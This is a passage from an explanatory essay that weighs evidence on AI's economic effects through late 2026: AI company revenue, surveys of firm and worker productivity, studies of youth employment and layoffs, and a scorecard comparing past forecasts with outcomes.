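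Patel also predicted that AI companies would earn hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030. The two companies need to grow by about half to reach $200 billion. Even at 20% a year, far below their recent pace, they would get there in early 2029, so the forecast will probably come true before 2030. Patel had tied it to significant progress on AI that learns on the job. If revenue reaches that level without such progress, customers will have found models very valuable without the ability he considers essential, and revenue will look like a poor measure of whether AI can learn on the job.

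He expects AI to bring in trillions in revenue only if it matches human workers. Revenue would reach $3 trillion in about two more years if it kept growing at its 2026 rate, but would take almost eight at 50% a year. OpenAI's flat revenue in the autumn makes two years look unlikely.

### What firms and their staff say has changed

In McKinsey's latest survey, *The state of AI in 2026* (2026), 37% of respondents said AI had made at least some contribution to their organisation's earnings before interest and taxes. The report describes this as essentially unchanged from the year before, when the figure was 39% (McKinsey, *The State of AI in 2025*, 2025). The 2026 survey had 1,719 respondents in 97 countries, according to IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*, so the two-point fall could easily be chance. Only 12% said their organisation was scaling up AI agents in IT, the business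 function where agents were most common, and 3% said so for manufacturing.

McKinsey found that eight in ten respondents thought AI had made them personally more productive. In May 2026, Gallup found that 65% of employees at organisations that had introduced AI said it had improved their productivity, but only 14% strongly agreed that it had transformed how work gets done there.

One explanation is that people are wrong about their own productivity, as the developers in METR's first trial were. Another is that the gains are real but don't show up in company accounts. A claims handler who saves half an hour a day saves the insurer nothing unless she handles more claims or it employs fewer handlers. Wilkins (2026), in *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs*, reports that the workplace analytics company ActivTrak found that people who use AI at work put in 90 minutes more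 a day than those who don't. Busy people may simply be keener to try AI, but the finding doesn't suggest that AI users work shorter days.

Executives see even less effect than McKinsey's respondents. In a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in four countries, published by the National Bureau of Economic Research, 89% reported no change in productivity from AI over the past three years, according to Trendflows' *The 50% Milestone No One Is Celebrating*. Agents couldn't do much for most of that period, so the results may already be out of date. Firms that are redesigning their work could also be in the dip of the productivity J-curve. This explanation is less convincing for the many firms where AI hasn't changed how work gets done, because they are probably not redesigning much.

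### Jobs

The best early study of AI's effect on pay and hours is *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), by the economists Humlum and Vestergaard. They surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations that seemed exposed to AI, including accountants, customer-support staff, journalists and software developers, and linked the answers to official records of the workers' pay and hours. Chatbots had become common in these jobs and users reported saving about 3% of their time, but average earnings and hours had not changed. The data were precise enough to rule out an average effect of more than about 2%.

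A second study found a large effect in a narrower group. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen used records from ADP, which runs the payroll for many American companies. Since late 2022, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed work, while employment of older workers in the same occupations had held up. *Goldman Sachs Counts 208,000 AI-Linked Layoffs Since 2023* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by August 2026 the same researchers put the shortfall at about 19%.

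Both results can be right, because Humlum and Vestergaard's data end in 2024 and mostly describe people who already had jobs. If an insurer stops hiring graduates as claims handlers but doesn't change its existing handlers' pay or hours, a study of the existing handlers would find no effect. Many of the companies in Anthropic's interviews had responded to AI this way.

The decline among young workers may have causes other than AI. It began when interest rates were rising and technology companies were ending a hiring spree. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors compared occupations within the same firm, which controls for shocks that affect the whole firm equally, but not for those that make firms cut junior programmers first. The decline later grew from 13% to 19%, which makes a one-off correction after the pandemic a less plausible explanation.

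Layoffs are a weaker guide than hiring. Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 American layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, Lichtenberg reports. That averages about 5,000 a month, while American employers lay off or dismiss roughly 1.7 million people in a typical month. The number of job cuts companies attribute to AI also varies far more than AI's ability to replace workers does. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas recorded 38,579 announced job cuts attributed to AI in May 2026 and 1,265 in October, a 97% drop.

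Goldman also modelled the wider effect, including people firms never hired, and estimated in June that AI was reducing employment in the affected industries by about 11,000 jobs a month. Over a year that is less than 0.1% of American jobs. The effect is concentrated in marketing, graphic design, customer service and some technology work. Construction jobs connected to data centres have risen 319,000 above trend since 2022. Building data centres has probably created more jobs so far than using AI has destroyed, though the construction jobs end when the buildings are finished.

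In a Census working paper, two-thirds of the firms that used AI mainly used it to help with tasks people were already doing, and 2% reported cutting jobs because of it, according to The Culled Criterion's *Census Data Show AI Spreading Inside Firms Before It Shows in Layoffs*.

Goldman's economist Joseph Briggs thinks the layoffs will come in a recession, since companies have historically delayed automation layoffs until downturns. He projects that AI could eventually displace one worker in 11, according to *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* (Lichtenberg, 2026). This diffusion lag would differ from the ones Narayanan and Kapoor describe. An insurer could have a capable AI and a finished redesign, and still keep its surplus staff until sales fell. Sceptics quoted in *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reply that bosses keep people for reasons that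 have little to do with output. If they are right, some of those staff would keep their jobs through the recession too.

### Productivity

Brynjolfsson argued in the Financial Times in February 2026 that AI had begun to raise national productivity. He estimated that American output per hour grew by about 2.7% in 2025, roughly twice its average over the previous decade.

AI could explain part of the extra 1.3 points or so of productivity growth in Brynjolfsson's estimate, but probably not most of it. The share of working hours spent using AI rose by 1.6 percentage points between late 2024 and August 2025. If people get a third more done in the hours when they use AI, and turn all the time they save into output, this would add about half a point to productivity.

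The investment boom is a rival explanation. American investment in AI hardware is $697 billion a year above its 2022 level, or 2.1% of GDP. Building a data centre adds to American GDP whether or not anyone later does useful work with it, although imported chips reduce the contribution.

Weak hiring is another possible explanation for rising productivity. American payrolls fell by 6,000 in November 2026, when forecasters had expected a gain of 90,000. If employers cut hours while output holds steady, output per hour rises, whatever the reason for the cuts. Economists can separate these explanations only by checking whether productivity has risen most in the industries that use AI most. Goldman has found that, outside manufacturing, industries with more AI have weaker job growth, but this alone doesn't show that their productivity has risen more, because struggling industries also shed jobs.

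### How the forecasts have done

In October 2026 Todd, who writes about AI and careers, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, underestimated AI most, along with the general public. AI experts were closer but still too slow, and the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Some of the forecasts he checked were:

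| Subject | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work done with AI's help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
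| Largest AI company's annualised revenue | $38 billion in September 2026 (*AI 2027*) | About $65 billion |
| GDP and employment | No large effects by now (most forecasters) | No large effects |

Forecasters were most wrong about what AI can do, less wrong about how much people would use and pay for it, and right about the wider economy. More than 1,000 AI researchers surveyed in December 2024 gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a mathematical problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one of those in September 2026. No forecast about jobs or output has missed by nearly as much. Narayanan and Kapoor would expect this pattern if invention and diffusion happen at different speeds. Aschenbrenner would also expect it shortly before a drop-in remote worker arrived.

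Todd had argued in 2025 that AGI might come by 2030, so he was partly assessing his own side's predictions. But he reports that two of his own forecasts were wrong, both of them much too slow. He says his median forecast of $225 billion for AI companies' revenue at the end of 2026 may have been too optimistic, but that the outcome is still within the range he gave.

Other forecasts give a different impression. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks the most prominent public predictions, and by August 2026 had counted one success and four failures. The failures include Hinton's claim about radiologists and the prediction by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. These two predictions were about AI doing people's jobs, whereas Todd mostly scored numerical forecasts of test results and revenue. Forecasters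 have tended to underestimate what AI can do and overestimate what employers would do with it.

Flat profits do little to separate the positions in this dispute, but revenue and the hiring of young workers tell them apart somewhat better:

| Position | What it predicts for these measures | What has held so far | What has not held, or is too early to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner | Modest gains while AI is hard to integrate, then a sudden jump, perhaps around the end of 2027 | Most firms report no effect on profit | Revenue has grown fast, but there has been no jump in profits or output |
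| Narayanan and Kapoor | Quick access, light use, and decades before large effects on the economy | AI assists a small share of working hours, and GDP and total employment show no large effect | Regular use and spending are rising quickly, so use may not stay light for long |
| Patel | Little value outside coding until AI can learn on the job, and hundreds of billions in revenue by 2030 | AI has not automated knowledge work as a whole | Revenue was already about ten times what he implied, and will probably pass $200 billion early |
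| Amodei | Faster spread than any earlier technology, but with limits, and up to half of entry-level white-collar jobs displaced within one to five years | People took up AI faster than PCs or the internet, and Anthropic's run rate rose ninefold in ten months | Employment of young workers in the most exposed jobs is down by about a fifth, not half, and the five years are not over |
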